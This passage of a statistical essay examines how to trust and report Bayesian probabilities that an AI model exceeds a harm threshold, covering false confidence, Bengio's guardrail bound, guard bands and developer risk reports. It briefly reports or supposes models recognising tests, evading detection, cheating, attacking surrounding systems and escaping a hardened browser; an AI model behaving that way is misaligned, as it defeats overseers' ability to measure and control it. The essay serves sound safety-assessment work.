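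Parts of the baseline are easier to check. In the ransomware scenario, each group of ten collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. Murray and colleagues believe that roughly 3,000 people do this kind of work. If they all worked in groups of ten that collected as much, the total would be about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments worldwide came to $813 million in 2024, so the figures are at least compatible. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage, and the comparison gives no information about the effect of AI.

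The SaferAI researchers want to register predictions before future uplift trials, which would test some of the estimates directly. They also predict a large increase in ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect that security companies would be able to see it. The cause of the increase would be harder to establish because AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

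For biological attacks, the main evidence from outcomes is the absence of attacks in recent years. This record is evidence only against a high past rate. Twenty years without an attack would have a probability of about 1% if the yearly chance of an attack were 20%, but 82% if it were 1%. Most of the record also comes from years when attackers had no capable AI to help them.

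## Conditions under which the posterior can be trusted

Every exceedance probability depends on a prior for the unknown harm rate and a model of how that rate produces the data. Bayes' rule gives probabilities that are correct on average if both are right. If either is wrong, the posterior can be narrow and mistaken, and more data can make it worse.

### What Bayes' rule guarantees

If the harm rates of many AI models follow the prior and their test results follow the assumed likelihood, the analyst's exceedance probabilities are calibrated at any sample size.

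Suppose half of all new models have a harm rate of 2 in 10,000, the other half have a rate of 8 in 10,000, and the threshold is 5 in 10,000. Testers find 3 harmful outputs in 10,000. A model with the lower rate would produce exactly that count 18% of the time, and a model with the higher rate would do so 2.9% of the time. The probability that this model exceeds the threshold is therefore 2.9/(2.9 + 18), or about 14%.

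The guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. An analyst who assumes that half of new models are of the worse kind would report a 14% probability that a model with 3 harmful outputs exceeds the threshold. If only 10% of new models were of the worse kind, 1.7% of the models with 3 harmful outputs would actually exceed it, and if 90% were, 59% would.

Even with the right prior, the guarantee holds on average over all models, not for each kind separately. About 4% of the worse models produce 3 or fewer harmful outputs, and the analyst gives each of these an exceedance probability of 14% or less, even though they all exceed the threshold. A developer who wants to limit how often a model above the threshold looks safe needs a different kind of guarantee.

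### Misspecification

A model of the data is misspecified if it gets wrong how the harm rate produces the data. Suppose a grader misses half of all harmful outputs, but the analyst assumes that it misses none. The true harm rate is 8 in 10,000, so the grader flags about 4 in 10,000. With a threshold of 5 in 10,000 and the Jeffreys prior, typical results are:

| Outputs tested | Flags | Exceedance probability | 90% credible interval, per 10,000 | Chance that such an interval contains the true rate |
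|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 35% | 1.7–8.5 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 40 | 7% | 3.1–5.2 | under 0.1% |
| 1 million | 400 | 0.0002% | 3.7–4.3 | practically zero |

The small test is the least misleading of the three because its interval is wide enough to include the true harm rate. The larger tests measure the flag rate more precisely, but the analyst mistakes the flag rate for the harm rate.

In general, the posterior moves towards whichever of the analyst's theories comes closest to the process that produced the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, measure this closeness by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They also describe a posterior that never settles. Suppose an analyst allows only two theories of a coin, 60% heads or 40% heads, and the coin is fair. After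 10,000 tosses, there is a chance of over 85% that the posterior favours one of these wrong theories by more than 1,000 to 1, so an analyst who looked only once would probably see near certainty. If the tossing continues, the favoured theory keeps changing forever.

One remedy is to add a discrepancy term that allows for errors in the model of the data, like the one in the harassment forecast. In the grader example, an analyst might allow for the grader catching anywhere from 40% to 100% of the harmful outputs. With a flag rate of 4 in 10,000, the harm rate is above 5 in 10,000 if the grader catches less than 80%. The exceedance probability is then roughly 70%, depending on the prior, and only evidence about the grader can change it, however many outputs the grader labels.

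### The false confidence theorem

Satellite operators face a related problem. They use noisy tracking data to compute the probability that two objects in orbit will collide, and move a satellite if the probability is high. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, show that worse tracking data can lower this probability and so make a situation look safe.

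Let $R$ be the combined radius of the two objects and $S$ the standard error of their estimated separation in each direction. Suppose their estimated distance at closest approach is $5R$. If $S$ is $3.5R$, the collision probability is about 1.5%. It falls to 0.12% if $S$ is $20R$ and to 0.002% if $S$ is $160R$. This effect, which engineers call probability dilution, occurs because the posterior spreads over a larger area as the tracking gets worse, while the region that means a collision stays the same size.

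The computed probability can be low even when the data point to a direct hit. In that case it is

$$1 - e^{-R^2/(2S^2)},$$

and no other estimate gives a higher value. If $S$ is $10R$, the analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident that the objects will miss each other. Balch and colleagues note that such ratios are common, because errors in predicted positions are usually hundreds of metres and satellites are only metres across.

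A stricter cut-off helps less as $S$ grows relative to $R$. A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. According to Balch and colleagues, this cut-off catches 91% of impending head-on collisions when $S$ is $10R$ and 65% when it is $20R$. When $S$ is more than about $34R$, it catches none.

They then prove a general theorem about probability distributions for a fixed unknown $\theta$, under mild technical conditions. For any true value of $\theta$ and any numbers $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ and for which

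$$P_{X\mid\theta}\big(\text{the posterior gives } A \text{ a probability of at least } 1-\alpha\big) \ge p.$$

Here $X$ stands for the data. In other words, there is always a false claim that the posterior will almost certainly support strongly. The proof uses a region around the true value of $\theta$ so small that the posterior rarely puts more than $\alpha$ of its probability there. The claim that $\theta$ lies outside this region is false, but the posterior gives it the remaining probability.

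Some of the false claims are harmless because they won't lead anyone to a bad decision. For example, if the harm rate is exactly 2.3 in 10,000, a posterior will give almost 100% probability to the claim that it differs from 2.3 by more than a billionth. Martin (2024) acknowledges that statisticians have largely dismissed the theorem partly for this reason, and investigates which claims it affects in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*

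He proves that, with normally distributed measurements and a flat prior, the problem affects the claim that the true value lies outside a curved convex region when it is actually on the region's edge. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The positions that mean a collision form a disc, so "no collision" is a claim of this kind. In one two-dimensional example, the posterior always gives more than 60% probability to the false claim that the distance is greater than it really is. The problem does not affect claims that divide the possibilities along a straight line.

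### When missing data make a harm rate look safe

A limit on a single harm rate is the safe kind of claim because it divides the possible rates at one point. Widening a posterior on the logarithm of the rate around the same centre moves the exceedance probability towards 50% rather than zero. With the uniform prior, scarce data make a model look dangerous. After 100 clean outputs, the exceedance probability for a threshold of 5 in 10,000 is still 95%. In Martin's example of a quantity that cannot be negative, the error is also on the high side.

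Dilution can occur when the harm rate is a product of several uncertain factors. Suppose a cyber attack has six steps, and an attacker with help from an AI model completes each with a probability of 70%. The whole attack then succeeds 11.8% of the time, which is above a threshold of 10%. The analyst knows none of these values, gives each step a uniform prior and runs trials. If 70% of the trials of each step succeed, the results are:

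| Trials of each step | Probability that the attack succeeds more than 10% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 10 | 33% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

With an action cut-off of 4.8%, a developer who ran no trials would release the model, and one who ran 10 trials of each step would not. This happens because of the prior. A seemingly neutral uniform prior for one step has a mean of 50%, so six of them together imply an average success rate of $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, and the analyst has unintentionally assumed that the attack is probably hard. The geometry also matches Martin's condition, because the combinations of six probabilities whose product exceeds 10% form a convex region, and "within the threshold" is the complement of that region.

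Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, likewise found that products and ratios worsen false confidence. In one of their examples, the true ratio of two averages is 10. Even with 100 observations of each quantity, the posterior has an over 80% chance of putting less than 5% of its probability between 6 and 14. The example is extreme because the denominator is very close to zero relative to the noise. A similar problem could arise when an analyst estimates uplift by dividing one small success rate by another.

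The risk is therefore greatest for models of severe harms, because these models multiply many factors. A weighted average of the harm rates in several domains is less exposed because it is a sum, and separate vague priors on the rates increase the total.

As a simple precaution, the analyst can calculate the exceedance probability before using any data. If it is below the action cut-off, as in the first row of the table, the developer could release the model without any evidence about it. In that case, the analyst should justify the prior for the whole attack, not just for each step.

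### The Bayesian replies

The main reply to the false-confidence objection is that it does not apply when the prior matches real frequencies. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) concedes this, even though it develops an alternative to Bayesian inference. If 3% of real six-step attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, then 3% would be the correct probability, before any trials, that such an attack's success rate exceeds 10%.

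This reply has some merit for satellites. Most objects that might come close to each other miss, and if they are scattered evenly over the uncertain area, very few poorly tracked pairs will collide. A low probability is then correct on average over all encounters. The critics instead calculate how often the method would give a warning in encounters that end in a collision. Both calculations can be right, so the dispute is partly about which kind of error an operator should control.

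NASA's practitioners mostly favor the posterior. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman acknowledge that the collision probability can produce a false sense of safety when positions are uncertain. But they conclude that operators deciding whether to act should treat diluted probabilities like any others, because there are practical reasons to presume that no action is needed. In the later *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (2024), Hejduk and Snow complain that many proposed replacements stop at the theory and ignore the practical problems of adopting them.

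The posterior is harder to trust for AI models than for satellite encounters. Space agencies can compare their computed collision probabilities with a long record of past encounters, but a developer releases only a few models a year, and new models may differ from earlier ones. Few developers could therefore show that their prior describes a real population of models. A satellite operator can also presume that two objects will miss each other, whereas a safety team usually has to show that its model is within the limit.

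### Bounds and ranges of probabilities

An alternative is to limit how often a method strongly supports a false claim. Balch and colleagues adopt Martin and Liu's criterion that, for every false claim, the chance that the method gives it a confidence of $1-\alpha$ or more must be at most $\alpha$. Ordinary confidence intervals satisfy this criterion. For satellites, Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position and moving the satellite whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. If the errors are normal and unbiased, an operator using ellipsoids of four standard errors would miss at most 0.227% of impending collisions.

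Instead of computing a collision probability, *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) tests the hypothesis that two orbiting objects will pass dangerously close, or computes a confidence interval for the distance between them. *Space Oddity?* (2021) also recommends estimating this distance, because the collision probability tends to be too low. The choice of method matters mainly when data are poor. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) found that both a p-value and the collision probability give a clear answer once the uncertainty is small enough.

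Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, recommend a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but has intervals with correct coverage for every true value. In their example, two objects will pass at a distance of 1.99, and any distance below 2 is a collision. The measured distance is 5, with a standard error of 2.5. The Bayesian collision probability is about 5%, while the confidence distribution gives 22%. The 90% Bayesian interval, from 2.01 to 9.57, just excludes the true distance, while the confidence interval, from 0 to 8.63, includes it. These figures come from a single data set, but in repeated simulations of such collisions, the confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time, however noisy the data were.

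This protection leads operators to move satellites that would have missed each other safely. If tracking errors are much larger than the distance between two objects, an operator who moved a satellite whenever the confidence in a collision was above 5% would do so in about 95% of encounters.

For the six-step attack, an analyst can compute an upper bound on the success rate of each step and multiply the bounds. If each bound has 99.2% confidence, all six hold with at least 95% confidence. With 7 successes in 10 trials of each step, the bound on the whole attack is about 76%. With no trials it is 100%, so a lack of data cannot make the model look safe. But a much harder attack, with 5 successes in 10 trials of each step, would still have a bound of about 39%. Lowering that bound to 6%, which is low enough to clear the model, would take about 100 trials of each step, half of them successful.

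A report can also give a range of probabilities. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) reviews methods that give each claim a lower and an upper probability, so "safe" and "unsafe" can both have little support when data are scarce. For 2 harmful outputs in 10,000, one-sided confidence bounds put the probability that the model exceeds the threshold between 0% and 12.5%. The upper end equals the p-value calculated earlier and needs no prior. A developer with an action cut-off of 4.8% could not clear the model, but the data also give no positive support to the claim that it exceeds the threshold.

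Bounds and ranges do not correct for misspecification. If the grader misses half of the harm, confidence intervals and credible intervals both narrow around the wrong rate as the sample grows.

### Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues apply the idea of a bound to individual actions. They propose estimating the risk of each action while the system is running, and refusing the action if the risk is too high. They propose this because tests before release are only spot checks, as Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, and an AI model may recognise them.

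The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories of the world. Each theory predicts how likely an action is to cause harm, and the guardrail uses the highest prediction from any theory that is still plausible. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

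For example, suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 30% |

The average prediction, weighted by the posterior, is 0.05%. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the guardrail drops theory C and uses theory B's prediction of 0.1% as the bound. With $\alpha$ at 0.05%, it keeps theory C, and the bound is 30%. If the guardrail blocks actions with a bound above 1%, it allows the action in the first case and blocks it in the second.

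Let $P(\tau^*)$ be the prior probability of the true theory and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true probability of harm is below this bound for every action at every time. The key step is to show that, if the true theory generates the data, the chance that its posterior probability ever drops below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. An $\alpha$ this small therefore keeps the true theory on the list with probability at least $1-\delta$.

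This result holds even when the data depend on one another and change over time. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule also works, which is to choose the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. With enough data, that theory's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

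### The assumptions and experiments behind the bound

Both results require the true theory to have a positive prior probability and to be on a countable list, meaning one whose entries could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the true theory is not on the list, the guarantee no longer applies, and the posterior may concentrate on a theory that wrongly predicts safety. This assumption is demanding for an AI system that deals with the open world, because no one could write down a complete theory of it. Bengio and colleagues discuss this and other limits of the bound, but little independent criticism seems to have appeared in print.

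One condition concerns how the system records harm. A theory of when harm occurs and a theory of when the system records harm make the same predictions while the recording works, so the data can't favour either. If the recording fails, the data favour the theory of when the system records harm. A grader that consistently misses some kind of harm creates the same problem.

Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds in a game with ten possible actions. Each action has a random reward whose average depends on an unknown list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The agent "dies" and the game ends if a reward exceeds a set limit. Otherwise the game lasts at most 25 steps. They ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and compared their bounds with the average prediction of all the theories and with a guardrail that was given the true theory.

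With a very small $\alpha$, the main guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005 in this game, which is in the overcautious range.

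The bound was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but this high success rate came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the bound was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. Like calibration on average, a good overall success rate can hide failures in the cases that matter most.

The game also favours all the Bayesian methods, because its true theory came from the same prior that the agent used. The results therefore show how much caution reduces performance when the assumptions hold, but not what happens when they fail. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with computing the posterior for large systems, finding the cautious theory quickly, and expressing ordinary-language safety rules as events with probabilities.

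### Checks on the posterior

Analysts have several ways to check a posterior, and each can miss errors that another would catch.

**Simulation-based calibration** tests whether the software computes the posterior correctly. The analyst draws a harm rate from the prior, simulates test results from it, computes the posterior and records where the true rate falls within it. If the software is correct, the true rate is equally likely to fall in any tenth of the posterior over many repetitions. But the simulated data follow the analyst's own assumptions, so an analyst who trusted a grader that misses half of the harmful outputs would still pass. The test can also miss errors that affect only very low harm rates. A uniform prior produces a rate below 5 in 10,000 only once in 2,000 draws on average, so a test with 1,000 draws could include none.

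**Posterior predictive checks** compare the real data with data simulated from the posterior. In the earlier example of 400 harmful outputs from 100 prompts, a model that treats all outputs as independent predicts about 4 for each prompt, give or take 2. If four prompts account for all 400, the model is clearly wrong. Comparing totals would not reveal this, because the analyst fitted the model to the total. The check covers only features that are in the data and that the analyst thinks to compare, so it can't detect harm that the grader missed.

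**Coverage on held-out cases** tests the whole procedure against outcomes that the analyst did not use, as in the earlier comparison with GPT-5.4's measured rates. It can reveal errors in the prior, the model and the inputs together. But distinguishing 90% coverage from 80% with reasonable reliability takes about 70 independent cases, and no developer has that many launches. If the same grader produces the forecasts and the outcomes, the test won't reveal that grader's errors.

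Proper scoring rules give forecasters the best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If a model exceeds its threshold, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 0.2% scores 0.996. But the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If the true probability is 2%, stating 0.2% worsens the expected score by only 0.0003. The logarithmic score penalises this error more heavily, but an analyst would still need a long record of forecasts to detect it.

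**Prior sensitivity analysis** repeats the calculation with several reasonable priors. Large differences between the results mean that the data are insufficient to answer the question. Agreement is weaker evidence that the posterior can be trusted, because every version uses the same model of the data. In the grader example with a million outputs, the uniform and Jeffreys priors both wrongly give an exceedance probability near zero.

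### Overconfident neural estimators

The computation is a particular concern when a neural network produces the posterior. Some scientific models can simulate data but have no likelihood that anyone can write down. In simulation-based inference, the analyst simulates many data sets from known parameter values and can train a network to infer those values from the data. An AI developer might use this method with a simulator of users and their conversations.

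*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested several such neural methods and an older one that compares simulated with real data. All of them could give overconfident posteriors, with too little probability away from the centre. Combining several networks reduced the problem. The tests did not cover score-based methods and other generative models, which came into use later, according to *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026).

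Their measure, expected coverage, averages coverage over values drawn from the prior. Like simulation-based calibration, it can therefore miss errors at very low harm rates. Overconfidence also matters for the guardrail, since Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate its posterior. If a network gave the true theory too little probability, that theory could be left off the list of plausible theories, and the proof would no longer apply. An agent might also learn to choose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

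*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* argues that overconfidence is much more harmful than underconfidence, because it can lead scientists to reject a true hypothesis. This also holds for a limit on a single harm rate if the developer acts at a probability below 50%. Widening the posterior around the same median may then lead the developer to restrict a safe model, but it can't clear a model whose median rate is above the threshold. However, when the dangerous outcomes fill a bounded region, as in a satellite collision, widening the posterior can hide the danger.

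### Conditions and tests

The table lists the conditions that must hold for a stated exceedance probability to be trustworthy. Test data alone can support the conditions on dependence and computation, but the others need outside evidence, such as human labels, real traffic or measurements after release.

| Condition | Test | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Representative inputs | Compare the test prompts with recent requests from users, by topic, language and length | The test leaves out the requests that cause most of the harm, or users' requests change after release |
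| Known grader error | Have people label flagged and unflagged outputs from the same AI model | The labelled set is too small or unlike the test, or people overlook the same harm as the grader |
| Modelled dependence | Compare the predicted and real spread of harmful outputs across prompts and conversations | The analyst counts reruns of the same prompt as independent evidence |
| A defensible prior | Try several priors, and calculate the exceedance probability before using any data | Vague priors on several factors combine into a strong prior on the total |
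| Sound computation | Run simulation-based calibration at realistic harm rates, and compare with a slower, more exact method | An approximation puts too little probability in the upper tail |
| A discrepancy term | Compare earlier forecasts with the rates measured after release | The analyst includes only sampling error, or estimates the term from too few launches |
| An unchanged system | Record the versions of the model, system prompt and filters, and repeat a fixed test after every update | The developer changes the system but keeps using the old posterior |
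| A model that behaves the same when tested | Check whether the model can tell tests from real use, and compare its behaviour in both | The model recognises the test and behaves better than it does with users |

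## Making and reporting the threshold decision

A developer that has an exceedance probability it can trust still has to decide what to do and explain the decision to others. If everyone agrees on the losses, the cost-ratio rule determines whether to release or restrict the model. Often, though, people disagree about the losses, the evidence is limited, or more evidence would be available in a month.

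### Guard bands and conformance probability

Testing laboratories face a similar decision when they certify that a product meets a limit. The international guide for this is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known as JCGM 106 after the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. ISO/IEC (2012) publish the same guidance. A laboratory first calculates the conformance probability, which is the probability that the true value is within the limit, given the measurement. For a harm rate with an upper limit, this is 100% minus the exceedance probability.

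The laboratory then sets an acceptance limit stricter than the real one. The gap between the two is the guard band. If measurement errors are normal with standard deviation $u$, prior information is negligible, and the laboratory measures $y$ against an upper limit $\tau$, the conformance probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-y}{u}\right).$$

With a guard band of $2u$, every product that passes has at least a 97.7% probability of conforming. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), UKAS's guide for the laboratories it accredits in Britain, uses guard bands of this width in some of its worked examples. Other examples accept a product if the probability of false acceptance is at most a stated maximum. The probability of false acceptance is an exceedance probability, and the stated maximum is an action cut-off.

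For a harm rate, the width of the guard band depends on the number of outputs tested. With a threshold of 5 in 10,000, the Jeffreys prior and the earlier cut-off of 4.8%, the limits are:

| Outputs tested | Most harmful outputs that still pass | Acceptance limit, per 10,000 | Guard band, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 38 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
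| 1 million | about 463 | 4.6 | 0.4 |

With fewer than about 3,900 outputs, even a clean test fails.

ISO/IEC distinguish the consumer's risk of accepting a bad item from the producer's risk of rejecting a good one. With 10,000 tests, a model exactly at the threshold passes 4% of the time, and a model with a harm rate of 2 in 10,000 fails 59% of the time. With 100,000 tests, the model at the threshold passes about 5% of the time, and the other fails about 0.01% of the time. The guard band therefore protects the public about equally well at both test sizes, while a small test mainly hurts the developer. This seems fair, because the developer decides how much to test.

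A guard band based on sampling error alone is too narrow for a forecast. The harassment forecast is typically off by a factor of nearly two, so its acceptance limit is 17 per 100,000 replies, compared with an assumed threshold of 50.

### Burden of proof

A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit, so that a measurement slightly over the limit isn't treated as a violation. JCGM gives the example of police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. If the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver broke a 100 km/h limit, they should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of 107 km/h or more.

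An AI developer could also get the benefit of the doubt. Suppose testers examine 10,000 outputs, with the same threshold of 5 in 10,000 and the Jeffreys prior. They can be at least 95% sure that the model is within the threshold if 0 or 1 outputs are harmful, and at least 95% sure that it exceeds the threshold if 9 or more are. For any count from 2 to 8, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. With only 1,000 outputs, no result can make testers 95% sure that the model is within the threshold, but 2 harmful outputs are enough to make them at least 95% sure that it exceeds it.

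The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they control the evidence and other people suffer much of the harm. The main objection is that there is always little evidence about a new model at first, so a strict burden also delays useful models, including ones that help defenders find security flaws. The cost-ratio rule already accounts for both considerations if someone can quantify them. If nobody can, a fixed burden of proof is a way to choose the cut-off in advance.

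The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign the Code commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that the available science can't yet fully assess.

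Failing to prove that a risk is low doesn't show that it is high. For example, Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim, but the risk could still be low.

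### When more testing is worth the delay

More data are worth having only if they could change the decision. Statisticians measure the benefit of more data with the value of information, which is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after seeing the new results.

Suppose that releasing a model above the threshold loses 20 units and restricting one below it loses one unit. The model with 2 harmful outputs in 10,000 has a 0.075 probability of exceeding the threshold, so releasing it now has an expected loss of $0.075 \times 20 = 1.5$ units. Restricting it has an expected loss of 0.92 units, so the developer should restrict it. Knowing the true harm rate would avoid the entire 0.92-unit expected loss.

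Now suppose the developer can test another 10,000 outputs first. It would then release the model if the new outputs include at most 3 harmful ones, which has a probability of 74%. The expected loss falls to 0.43 units:

$$0.92 - 0.43 \approx 0.49.$$

The test is therefore worth running if the combined loss from testing and delay is less than about half the loss from a wrongful restriction. Testing another 90,000 outputs instead would take nine times as many tests but be worth only about 1.6 times as much, or about 0.80 units, because most of the benefit comes from the first few results.

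More replays would barely improve the harassment forecast, because the forecast discrepancy would remain. The developer would do better to make the replays more realistic, or to release the model to a small group and measure the harm rate directly. The EU Code lists gradually expanding access, based on monitoring, as a possible safety measure.

The downsides of delaying a release should also include the harm from the model that stays in use. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 per 100,000, already above the assumed threshold. Holding back GPT-5.4 would not have brought the rate below the threshold unless OpenAI had also added a filter or changed the older model.

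### Disputed costs and unequal severity

People who disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can still agree on whether to restrict a model. If the exceedance probability is $p$, restricting the model is the better choice when a miss is more than $(1-p)/p$ times as bad as a false alarm. When $p$ is 7.5%, this break-even ratio is about 12, and reasonable people might disagree about whether a miss is that much worse. For harassment, where $p$ is 30%, the ratio is 2.3, so someone who thinks a miss is 5 times as bad and someone who thinks it is 500 times as bad should both want the model restricted. Reporting the break-even ratio lets readers apply their own values.

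The exceedance probability can still rank models badly, because it doesn't show how far above the threshold a harm rate might be. Suppose model A has the posterior from 2 harmful outputs in 10,000, with an exceedance probability of 7.5% and a mean of 2.5 in 10,000. Model B may have a serious flaw, so its harm rate has a 97% probability of being 1 in 10,000 and a 3% probability of being 100 in 10,000. Under the 4.8% cut-off, the developer would restrict A and release B, although B's expected harm rate is higher, at 4.0 in 10,000. B's average excess over the threshold, counting rates below it as zero, is about 30 times as large as A's.

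A developer could therefore require both a low exceedance probability and a low expected harm. If one kind of harm is worse than another, the expected harm is

$$E[H] = \sum_j s_j\,E[\theta_j],$$

where $\theta_j$ is the rate of harm type $j$ and $s_j$ is the harm caused by each case. For example, suppose a model produces 30 insults and 1 credible threat in 100,000 replies. If a threat is 50 times as bad as an insult, the single threat contributes more to the total than all the insults. If people's estimates range from 10 to 100 times as bad, the threat could contribute anything from a third as much as the insults to more than three times as much. It is better to publish the rates separately than to hide this disagreement inside a single score.

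### Revisiting the decision after release

The posterior at release becomes the prior for later data, and a fairly small sample of real use can outweigh a forecast as uncertain as the one for GPT-5.4. That forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, which, given the typical error of past forecasts, meant about a 30% probability of exceeding 50 per 100,000. If the first 100,000 real replies had then contained 63 cases of harassment, the probability would have risen to about 95%.

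The probability cut-off for withdrawing a model may differ from the one for releasing it. People may have built the model into their work, so wrongly withdrawing it can do more harm than wrongly holding it back. If wrongly withdrawing it does 2 units of harm instead of 1, and leaving an over-limit model in use is still 20 units worse than withdrawing it, the cut-off rises from 1/21 (about 5%) to 2/22 (about 9%).

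Developers who sign the EU Code must monitor their models after release and, if a risk becomes unacceptable, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. They must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for release would no longer hold. A developer could meet this requirement with a numerical trigger, such as restricting the model if the exceedance probability passes 9%.

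Some triggers should concern the safeguards instead of the harm rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons. Any estimate that assumed working filters would have been wrong for those chats. Tests can also change. In September 2026, almost three weeks after release, OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card and added the model's results on the new versions.

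Fewer recorded incidents may not mean less risk. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected fairly obvious misbehaviour, such as cheating. METR could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An analyst who updates a posterior on a falling incident count also needs to assess whether detection has become harder.

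### What developers and regulators currently state

OpenAI's decisions about Astra show how a developer can act on a threshold without stating a probability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

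"Cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 2% or 70%. The phrase is workable as a reason for precautions, since the burden of proof falls on the claim that the model is below the threshold, but outsiders cannot tell from it how close the decision was. The threshold also includes words such as "many" and "hardened", which OpenAI would have to define more exactly before anyone could calculate a probability of crossing it.

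OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, again without giving a probability.

The evidence for the safeguards includes rates. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to tempt a model to attack surrounding systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests. Under the Jeffreys prior, if Astra made no attempts in 100 tests, there is a 5% probability that its true rate is above 1.9%. For 1,000 tests, that bound falls to 0.19%.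 Neither bound is the probability of severe harm, which also depends on attackers, monitoring and how closely the tests resemble real use.

Anthropic makes similar judgements in words. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1). It judges that the model has not reached the threshold for help with novel ones (CB-2), but holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". For a test of influence campaigns, it reports a third result, "inconclusive", because the test was too easy and used simulated people as targets.

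One test result used for CB-1 shows why a guard band matters. On a long virology task, the model scored 0.81, just above the 0.80 level that Anthropic considers notable. If the standard error were 0.02, the probability that the true score was above 0.80 would be only about 69%. This uncertainty matters little here because Anthropic already applies the CB-1 safeguards, but a similar margin could decide whether another model receives them.

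Anthropic also uses something like a guard band for its cyber filters. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, and it accepts that the filters will block some harmless requests.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", a change it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. In April, it had called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still referred to very low alignment risk for Fable 5. Readers can tell from these labels that the assessed risk rose, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold.

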